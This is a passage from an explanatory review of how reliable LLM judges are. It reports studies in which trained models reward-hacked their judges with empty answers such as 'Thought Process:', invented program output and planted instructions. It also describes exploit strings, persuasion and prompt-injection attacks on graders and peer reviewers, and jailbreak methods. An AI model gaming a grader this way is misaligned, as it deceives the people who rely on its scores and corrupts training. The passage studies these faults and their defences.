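Subtracting the baseline does not seem to fully remove the effect of general preferences for length or style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them more than other models do will choose its own answers unusually often, and the baseline won't capture this because it averages over answers from many other models. The score therefore shows that a judge favours the kind of answer it writes, but not that it favours an answer because it wrote it. *Beyond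 the Surface* (2025) likewise found that both response style and the data used in a judge's later training affect self-preference.

The equal-quality scores also came from models. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the scores on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose difficult cases for this check, but some of the supposedly equal answers probably differed in quality.

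### When is style part of quality?

People also like clear, well-organised answers, so rewarding style isn't always a mistake. If a benchmark is meant to predict which answer users will prefer, formatting should count as much as it does for users. Four of Soumik's five judges probably gave it more weight than that. But formatting shouldn't affect a verdict on whether a sum is correct or a reply is harmful, even if it sways people too.

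Ranking models by human preference and ranking them by correctness can give quite different results. Feuer and colleagues compared the rankings of eight models on Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge, with their rankings on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, but only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, which mostly test against known answers. Chatbot Arena's rankings also differed from those of HELM (a correlation of 0.68) and LiveBench (0.65). Eight models are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that a judge can match human preferences fairly well and still be a poor guide to correctness.

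Extra length can add information or only repeat it. If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a sentence about the signs of bleeding may make the answer more useful, while repeating the warning in different words only makes it longer. A criterion such as "lists the signs of bleeding" rewards the added information but not the repetition. A general request to score completeness leaves the judge to decide what counts.

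## Can an answer with no content be marked correct?

Some judges accept answers that have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this by accident while training Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the rewards by comparing each answer with a reference answer and returning yes or no. During training, the answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words).

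The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. It replied "Thought Process:" to 94% of them, with nothing after the colon, and most of its other replies were phrases like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

### Ten empty answers

To find out how common the fault was, Zhao and colleagues chose ten answers that contain no solution. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and versions of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

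The researchers tried each empty answer on about 18,000 questions from five datasets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH harder school problems, and AIME olympiad-level ones. The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover a range of subjects. The judge saw the question, the empty answer and the reference answer. General-purpose models were prompted to return "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, so every "yes" was a false positive.

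| Judge | Average false positive rate | Worst phrase and dataset | Kappa with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
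| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM are models that researchers trained specifically to check answers. The rest are general-purpose models.

Qwen 2.5 72B accepted two thirds of the empty answers, even though its kappa with people was 0.88, close to the best in the table. That kappa comes from 500 ordinary attempts by another model, few of which would have been empty, so a team that validated the judge in the usual way would not have discovered the problem.

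On a benchmark, the fault may do little harm, because models seldom answer a question with "Solution". Blank answers are more likely, for example when a request times out. GPT-4o marked a single space correct on 36% of GSM8K questions. A simple program can reject blank answers before they reach the judge, but listing every empty phrase is harder. GPT-4o marked "Let's do this step by step.", which was not among the original ten, correct on 50% of GSM8K questions.

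Some newer judges, released in 2026, do much better. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 worthless answers on 471 maths problems. Qwen 3.8 27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other twelve. Qwen 3.6 35B had essentially one weakness, an answer consisting of a single opening brace.

The rates also depend on the set-up. In the same study, Qwen 2.5 7B marked "Thought process:" correct on 86% of problems, while Zhao and colleagues measured 4% to 24% across their five datasets. The two studies used different prompts and problems, so a low rate in one study does not show that a judge is safe with another prompt.

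In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, an earlier study of public leaderboards, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. With a GPT-4 model as the judge, their best text had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The best verified scores from real models were 57.5%, 82.6 and 8.96.

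However, these high scores required text that imitated the grading form. Plain constant answers such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Each comparison also included a real answer to the same question, which probably makes a worthless one easier to reject.

### Does the judge answer the question itself?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and then check their own solution against the reference answer. Suppose the question is how many apples there are in three boxes of four, the reference answer is 12, and the answer to be graded is "Solution". A judge might work out 12, match it to the reference and return "yes", even though the graded answer contains no number. The researchers occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet solve questions this way.

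To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. They also tried a prompt that asked for written reasoning and took the majority verdict of five runs. The table shows the average false positive rates for Qwen 2.5 72B.

| Dataset | Standard prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
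| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |

Without the question, the errors almost disappeared on maths, as the explanation predicts. But removing the question also makes the task easier, since the judge only has to see that "Solution" is not "12", so the errors might have fallen even if the judge had never solved anything.

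The NaturalReasoning result is harder to explain. The judge still accepted half of the empty answers without a question to solve, so there must be another cause as well. Reference answers to open questions can be long passages, and the prompt puts the reference straight after the answer. The judge may therefore have treated the reference as the rest of an answer that began with "Solution". This is only a guess, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a test of it.

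The differences between datasets give mixed support to the idea that a judge accepts empty answers because it has solved the question itself. If that were the reason, it should accept them most often on easy questions. This was true of o1, which accepted 17.6% on GSM8K and 0.4% on AIME, and of GPT-4o, which accepted 21.5% and 3.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite, accepting 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. Claude may only work out a solution when a problem is hard, but that would need checking.

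A better test would keep the question but supply a wrong reference answer, such as 15 when the correct answer is 12. A judge that compares its own solution with the reference would then reject the empty answer "Solution", because 12 does not match 15. A judge that accepts "Solution" for some other reason might still accept it.

Written reasoning had mixed effects too. It made Qwen 2.5 72B much better on the mixed-subject questions and slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH. It raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%, and its rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. This fits the idea that the judge solves the question itself, since written reasoning gives a small model room to do the calculation. But Llama 3 8B improved on every dataset, and its rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. Reasoning and voting changed together in this experiment, so their separate effects are unknown.

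Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty answers, either. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest, but its kappa with people was only 0.10, so it was useless as a judge. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that the smallest model just compares strings, that the next two match meanings too loosely, and that the largest solve the question themselves. Of these models, the 14-billion version looks best, because it had the same kappa with people as the 72-billion version (0.88) and accepted far fewer empty answers.

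### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the fault through training. They added 20,000 opening sentences to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. To make these sentences, they had GPT-4o mini solve questions and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one introduces a solution that will begin by finding the sets A and B. They labelled all of these sentences "no" and trained two Qwen 2.5 models on the combined data. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the additions.

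The resulting judges, Master-RM 7B and 32B, accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty answers, respectively. Their agreement with people barely fell, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.87.

The cut-off sentences probably account for less than half of this improvement. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained on the original 160,000 answers, already accepted only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B, the model it was built from. Part of that difference could come from Multi-sub RM's prompt, which differed from the one given to the general-purpose models. The cut-off sentences mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

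In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested whether this protection extends to other strings. They collected hundreds of short strings that had made general-purpose judges accept wrong answers, and submitted each one as the whole answer. Their main measure counts a question as a failure if any of the strings gets a "yes". By this measure, Master-RM failed on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset, and Multi-sub RM on 2% to 11%. The extra training examples seem to have given almost no protection against new strings.

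General-purpose judges did far worse. Six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each graded questions from four datasets, and the failure rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 model-dataset pairs. With Zhao's ten phrases, the failure rate averaged 54% to 72% on three datasets and 97% on GSM8K.

The 90% figure counts a question if any of hundreds of strings fooled the judge, while the median string succeeded 30.3% of the time. On MATH, the most effective string fooled Llama 3.3 70B on 33% of questions, the best 70 together reached 71%, and it took all 936 to reach 99.85%. Some of the strings were ordinary, such as a bare "Okay," which Qwen 3 30B accepted as correct on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset.

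Replacing the whole answer is also the easiest attack. When Li and colleagues kept a wrong answer and added a string after it, the failure rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for Multi-sub RM and Master-RM. These rates still count a failure if any of the strings succeeds. Judges apparently reject wrong answers much more reliably than missing ones.

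The two studies' results still conflict for General-Verifier. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 87% of AIME problems, while Li and colleagues, using the same ten phrases on AIME, recorded no failures for it. This is possibly because Li and colleagues take the judge's first word as its verdict, which may not suit a judge designed to write out its reasoning first.

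### What a model in training learns to exploit

A judge's weakness matters in training only if the model being trained finds it. Li and colleagues tested whether this happens by training a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen 3 30B as the judge. They used the ordinary judge in half of the runs and a version fine-tuned to reject strings like those in their collection in the other half. They never showed the model any of the strings. They did the same with GSM8K.

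| | MATH, ordinary judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, ordinary judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Correct answers during training | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

About 88% of the false positives under the ordinary judge were empty outputs. Hardening the judge almost eliminated this exploit.

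Li and colleagues say a run has collapsed if it has at least 200 false positives, which is a low threshold because each run produced 8,000 answers. Three GSM8K runs passed it, with 236, 275 and 5,629 false positives. Hardening the judge didn't prevent every failure. In two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, the answers still shrank to fewer than 30 words on average. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, produced fewer false positives with the ordinary judge, between 96 and 191 in each of three runs.

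A judge's resistance to the collected strings was a poor guide to whether it was safe to use in training. General-Verifier failed on less than 4% of questions in the test with strings, but when it supplied the rewards, all five runs collapsed and about half of the outputs were false positives. When an answer broke off before reaching a result, General-Verifier made one up in its own explanation and then approved it. This is more direct evidence than the prompt experiments provided that a judge can supply a missing answer.

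Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which weakness a model will find first. They multiplied how often the model produces a given phrase by how often the judge accepts it, and called the result exposure. In their runs the model wrote 256 answers per training step:

rewards per step = 256 × share of answers that are the phrase × share that the judge accepts

Suppose 4% of the answers are "Solution" and the judge accepts 30% of those, while 0.3% are "True" and the judge accepts 90% of those. "Solution" then earns about three rewards per step and "True" earns 0.7. We would expect the model to exploit "Solution" first, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept "True".

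In 36 training runs with seven judges, the model learned to exploit the judge 12 times. Each time, it started with the phrase that had the highest exposure. That phrase was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs, so someone testing the judge alone would have identified the wrong weakness in the other 6.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the general-purpose model it was built from. The specialised judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it marked "Thought process:" correct on 61% of problems, compared with 37% for the general-purpose model. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited the specialised judge in all three runs and the general-purpose one in one of three.

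The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. In these runs it wrote eight answers to each question, and training compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the others in its group. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, training pushes the model toward that answer with a strength of about 2.5, compared with 0.5 for each accepted answer if the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, an empty answer is often the only one to earn a reward.

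The main weakness of this study is that the researchers planted the phrases. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, and in control runs without planting, the model never learned to exploit the judge. The researchers therefore mixed the phrases into about a quarter of its earlier training examples. In six further runs they planted only two phrases, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and the prediction was right every time. Planting may still make exploitation look more likely than it is for a model of this size. But nobody planted "Thought Process:" in Zhao's original run, or the empty outputs in Li's.

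### Can training tolerate a judge's errors?

There is a serious case that these dangers are overstated. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, whose grader prompt came up earlier, subtitle their paper "LLM Post-training is Robust to Erroneous Rewards". They trained Qwen 3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using a range of judges to supply the rewards, and three leading models scored the results. Models trained with one cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average within about 1 point of those trained with the best judge. They achieved 95% of the available improvement, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the leading models. In earlier work, Plesner and colleagues added random errors to the rewards for coding tasks, and error rates of up to 20% lowered scores by only about 1 point.

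Suppose a judge makes random errors, accepting 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whatever the wrong answers look like. Correct answers still earn more on average, so training pushes the model towards them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that comparing answers within a group cancels the false positive rate and leaves a signal scaled by Youden's J, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models on a benchmark. Here J is 0.95 − 0.20, or 0.75, so the push towards correct answers is three quarters as strong as it would be with a perfect judge.

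This no longer works if the judge reliably accepts one kind of wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers, 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 80% of answers that say only "Solution". A model that solves 20% of the problems gets an average reward of 0.23 by trying to solve them (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) and 0.80 by writing "Solution". Trying gives a higher reward only if the model can solve more than 83% of them. If the judge accepts "Solution" 12% of the time, the break-even point drops to about 8%, so writing "Solution" gives a higher reward only on problems that the model almost never solves.

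Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two models on sums with decimals, where a program can check every answer, and adding chosen errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

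Checkers that accepted wrong answers in a predictable way did lasting damage. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to add the word and stopped improving before they had mastered the sums. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had begun writing what looked like a program and making up its output, and the checker rewarded this even though it made their answers worse.

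The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. In another, it accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer errors, but training went worse. Egashira and colleagues chose these errors by hand for a narrow task, so the experiment shows that such harm is possible but not how often real judges cause it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty tests for code, also points out that the work that found training tolerates errors had modelled them as random.

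Plesner and colleagues' newer results are harder to dismiss because they used real judges, with whatever systematic errors those judges had. Training went well with several of these judges, which suggests that exploitable faults don't always ruin a run. Rubrics may help, since a judge would have to wrongly credit an empty answer on many criteria to give it a high score. But Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specifically for reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a judge's faults), and some of their runs went badly.

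Qwen 3 8B scored 0.16 on the hard HealthBench questions before training. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge raised its score to 0.34, but training with a copy of itself as the judge lowered it to 0.08. Both judges had an F1 of 0.76 for agreement with the leading models, so the usual check would not have distinguished them. The researchers could not find the cause of the drop. In another run, the smallest model trained with LFM2 24B, a weak judge, and its answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. That looks a lot like the collapse in Zhao's run, although the paper does not identify it as an exploit.

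In other runs, answers to the legal and financial questions grew longer instead, from an average of roughly 2,000 tokens to almost the limit of 5,000, whichever judge supplied the rewards. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but the judges may also have been biased toward longer answers. The three leading models that scored the results may share that bias and so have counted some of the exploitation as improvement.

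The claim of robustness holds for random errors and for some real judges, but not for a fault that a model can learn to trigger. Teams that train against a judge can look for such faults by sampling answers from the model they are about to train, as Lyu and colleagues did, and by reading some of the highest-scoring answers during training. Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to the exact checker at intervals. One step in ten was mostly enough to rescue stalled runs, but preventing a collapse took every second step. No exact checker exists for medical or legal advice, so people would have to do the grading.

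## Can text written to persuade or instruct the judge raise its mark?

A judge receives its instructions and the answer it grades as one sequence of text. A label can show where the answer begins, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the text after it only as material to grade. The writer of an answer can therefore address the judge as well as the user.

Persuasion gives the judge a reason to rate the answer highly, while an embedded instruction tells it what verdict to return. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. Adding that a pharmacist has approved the advice is persuasion, and adding an order to give full marks is an embedded instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. Neither addition makes the advice safer, so a sound judge should not raise the answer's mark for either.

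Being open to persuasion isn't always a fault. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on hard legal questions from real cases, and it doesn't claim that there is a correct level of persuadability for a judge. Maths gives a cleaner test because a wrong answer stays wrong whatever appeal is made to the judge.

### Persuasive wording in wrong answers

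In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive wording. The table shows the change in score for four of the judges, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Appeal to | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
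|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own past verdicts | +4.9% | +2.4% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Effort that deserves a fair return | +2.6% | +2.1% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| The judge's role as a logical model | +4.6% | +1.5% | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| An expert's approval | +4.6% | +1.4% | +0.9% | −1.0% |
| The judge's vanity | +0.5% | +1.1% | +0.9% | −1.1% |
| Majority opinion | +0.6% | +1.4% | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Pity | −1.2% | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.8% |

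These effects are small. The largest on any single benchmark was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its average from 3.88 to 4.19. The paper concludes that every judge is vulnerable, but GPT-4o lowered its score in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark. The baseline was the unaltered solution rather than one with a neutral sentence added, so adding any text at all could account for part of such a small change.

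Larger judges were not reliably harder to persuade. Qwen 2.5 72B raised its score in 30 of the 42 combinations, compared with 40 for the 14B version, but the appeal to past verdicts shifted its scores more than it shifted the 14B version's. Llama 3.1 70B was persuaded more often than Llama 3.1 8B.

Combining two appeals had a bigger effect, and the most effective pair raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by 6% to 11%. When the same judge compared two solutions, the appeal to past verdicts raised the altered solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason first tended to make it more susceptible, because it included the persuasive claims in its reasoning.

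False authority still affects the judges of late 2026. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every conventional judge tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. This figure counts all changed verdicts, so some may have gone against the answer with the citations.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

In mid-2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers posted online before peer review. Nikkei found 17 such papers, with the instructions in tiny or white type, according to heise online's *Give only positive reviews*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reported that the lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries and that most worked in computer science. Some of the researchers told Nikkei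 that they were countering "lazy" reviewers. This is a weak defence, because a request for praise benefits the author whether or not it exposes a lazy reviewer. The Decoder reported that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) then searched its own submissions and found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls the practice misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. It compares the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. The conference was about a week away, so the organisers let the papers stand and reported the authors to its board. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any such attempt.

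In 2026 ICML's organisers used the same trick to catch reviewers. They hid an instruction in every submission for language models to include certain phrases in their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. NeurIPS, another AI conference, adopted the method later that year. One NeurIPS reviewer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

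In ICML's trials, most leading models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. But including a harmless phrase is a much smaller request than giving an undeserved mark. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested the larger request on 12 models by hiding an instruction to review the paper favourably. They looked at papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. These are some of the results for papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a third AI conference:

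| Judge | Papers first scored below 8 | Share of these whose score rose | Share of these that reached 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.7% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9.4% | 35.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.8% | 75.6% | 63.4% |

When the instruction was present, Gemini 3 Flash gave higher scores to about 10% of all papers and GPT-5.4 to about 7%. This gap is much smaller than the apparent tenfold difference in vulnerability, because Gemini 3 Flash had already given most papers at least 8. Hardly any of GPT-5.4's increases took a paper to 8, and some may be ordinary variation between runs, because the measure counts rises without subtracting falls. The rates also depend on the papers and the rating scale. GPT-4o mini raised 96% of its low scores on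 papers from NeurIPS 2022.

Banning hidden text doesn't stop writers from persuading the judge with visible text. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used AI reviewers' feedback to rewrite how papers presented their work, while keeping the experiments, figures and results fixed. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. Recasting the related work or expanding the discussion helped more than polishing sentences. Attempts to explain away a weakness often backfired.

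Some of that gain may be deserved, since clear presentation is part of a good paper. Some may be luck, because review scores vary from run to run and the search kept the version that scored best. Even so, a gain of this size without new evidence would be a problem for a conference that relied on such scores.

### How much do the judge and the prompt matter?

Research on these attacks is still limited. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works for their survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, and selected 45, including work on judges used to carry out or detect attacks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest single experiment. Its test suite, RobustJudge, covers 8 defences and 15 attack methods, which range from fixed instructions to automated searches for effective text.

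Its headline rates are very high. On translations, the strongest attack succeeded 94.6% of the time when four judges scored single answers, and 51.1% when they compared a bad answer with a good one. However, the definition of success is loose. For single answers, the researchers subtract the change in a separate automatic measure of quality from the change in the judge's score, and count any positive result:

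result = change in judge's score / 10 − change in measured quality

If the judge's score stays at 3 out of 10 but the added text lowers measured quality from 0.40 to 0.35, the result is +0.05 and the attack counts as a success. The pairwise rate includes every failure to choose the good answer, even those that would have happened without an attack.

The average effect on the mark is more informative than the success rate. Seven attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time, but their average effect was only 0.12, equivalent to 1.2 points out of 10. For gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the average was 0.26, and one attack reached 0.86. Neither reasoning models nor models trained specifically as judges were consistently safer.

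Changing the grading prompt could matter as much as changing the judge. This table shows how often one attack left a judge failing to choose the better translation, under three existing prompts and one that the researchers optimised to resist that attack:

| Judge | Simple prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | Google Vertex prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9% | 3.3% | 7.1% | 14.2% |
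| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 1.7% |

The optimised prompt helped Qwen and Mistral a lot, but it did worse than all three existing prompts with OpenChat, the model on which the researchers had developed it. The paper still says that the optimised prompt consistently beats the existing ones.

These four judges are small and old. In late 2026, Subramanian tested newer ones on 150 pairs of answers each from JudgeBench and LLMBar. The wrong answer in each pair had an added note that the answer had been verified and deserved to win. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. Some were decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing any text.

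| Judge | Type | Correct verdicts that the note reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Conventional | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | Conventional | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Conventional | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Conventional | 2.3% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | Decision model | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Conventional | 77.3% |

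The note almost never misled the leading judges. Haiku's accuracy even rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. That helped only because the note was always on the wrong answer, and such a judge might also penalise a correct answer that truthfully mentions a check.

The low rates apply to a few fixed texts, so they don't show how well these judges would resist someone who kept revising an attack until it worked. RobustJudge gives an example of the difference from a commercial judge run by Alibaba. Standard attacks barely changed the judge's scores, but an automated search combined with irrelevant padding raised a flawed answer's overall score to about 8 out of 10. The paper reports this result for only one answer.

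### Which defences help?

Li, Xu and colleagues compared the eight defences on translations. Without a defence, attacks succeeded roughly 60% of the time by the study's loose measure. The last column shows how well each defence preserved the judge's normal function. For the three filters, this is the share of harmless answers they let through. For the others, it is how closely the judge's scores on harmless answers matched its usual ones.

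| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal function kept |
|---|---|---|
| Break words into unusual pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Filter out improbable passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Have a language model screen for attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Filter out improbable answers | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Use a structured format and remove reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Mark where the answer starts and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
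| Warn the judge about attacks | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

The simple changes to the prompt did almost nothing to stop attacks, and the defences that stopped many attacks also disrupted ordinary grading. The language-model screen offered the best trade-off, but it still blocked a third of harmless answers. It also reads the suspicious text, so an attacker who knew about it could try to persuade or instruct it too. The researchers did not test attackers who knew which defence was in place.

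A warning may work better with a stronger judge. Subramanian's leading judges mostly followed the warning they were given, while Qwen 3.5 4B failed despite having the same one. There was no run without the warning, so it's unclear how much it contributed.

Splitting the verdict into separate yes-or-no questions about each answer also made the note less effective against eight of the nine vulnerable decision models. But it made DReX-Max, the most resistant model, more vulnerable to a different embedded instruction, whose success rate rose from 5.1% to 21.7%.

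### Attack rates and ordinary error rates

These tests measure what can happen when someone tries to influence the judge, but the error rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people try. If one answer in 1,000 contained an embedded instruction and the judge followed 77% of them, the instructions would change fewer than one verdict in 1,000. A benchmark of ordinary chatbot answers may lose little accuracy this way. The risk is greater where writers gain from a high mark, as in exams. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an embedded instruction added an average of 6.4 points out of 27 when the grading prompt had no protection.

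Training can produce such text without a human attacker. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that, while training against a judge, learned to write embedded instructions and to invent requirements for the user's task that its own answer met. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and mark the competing answer down. As with the empty answers described earlier, training can make a rare exploit common, which moves the judge's error rate towards the rate measured under attack.

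## How reliable are safety judges on the outputs of attacked models?

Testers often use jailbreaks to try to break a model's safeguards, then have a judge decide which of its answers are harmful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, concluded that judges do this only slightly better than chance. They attribute this to three kinds of distribution shift. First, an attack can distort an answer until it looks unlike anything in the judge's validation data. Second, each answering model has its own style, so a judge validated on one model may misjudge another's answers. Third, some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others, such as explicit violence.

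### The Coin Flip experiment

Schwinn and colleagues took 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark, and put them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five methods of attack:

- **Direct prompting** sends the plain request several times.
- **GCG** searches for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply.
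- **GCG-REINFORCE** does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- **PAIR** has a second model keep rewriting the request.
- **Best-of-N** sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of the request and keeps the answer that a judge considers most harmful.

A preliminary judge, a fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT, scored all the answers. People then labelled 6,642 answers, all of which it had flagged as harmful. They rated each from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them.

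Four specialised judges from 2024 graded the answers: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 of the answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. On answers to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. The paper gives the average accuracy across all judges as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption.

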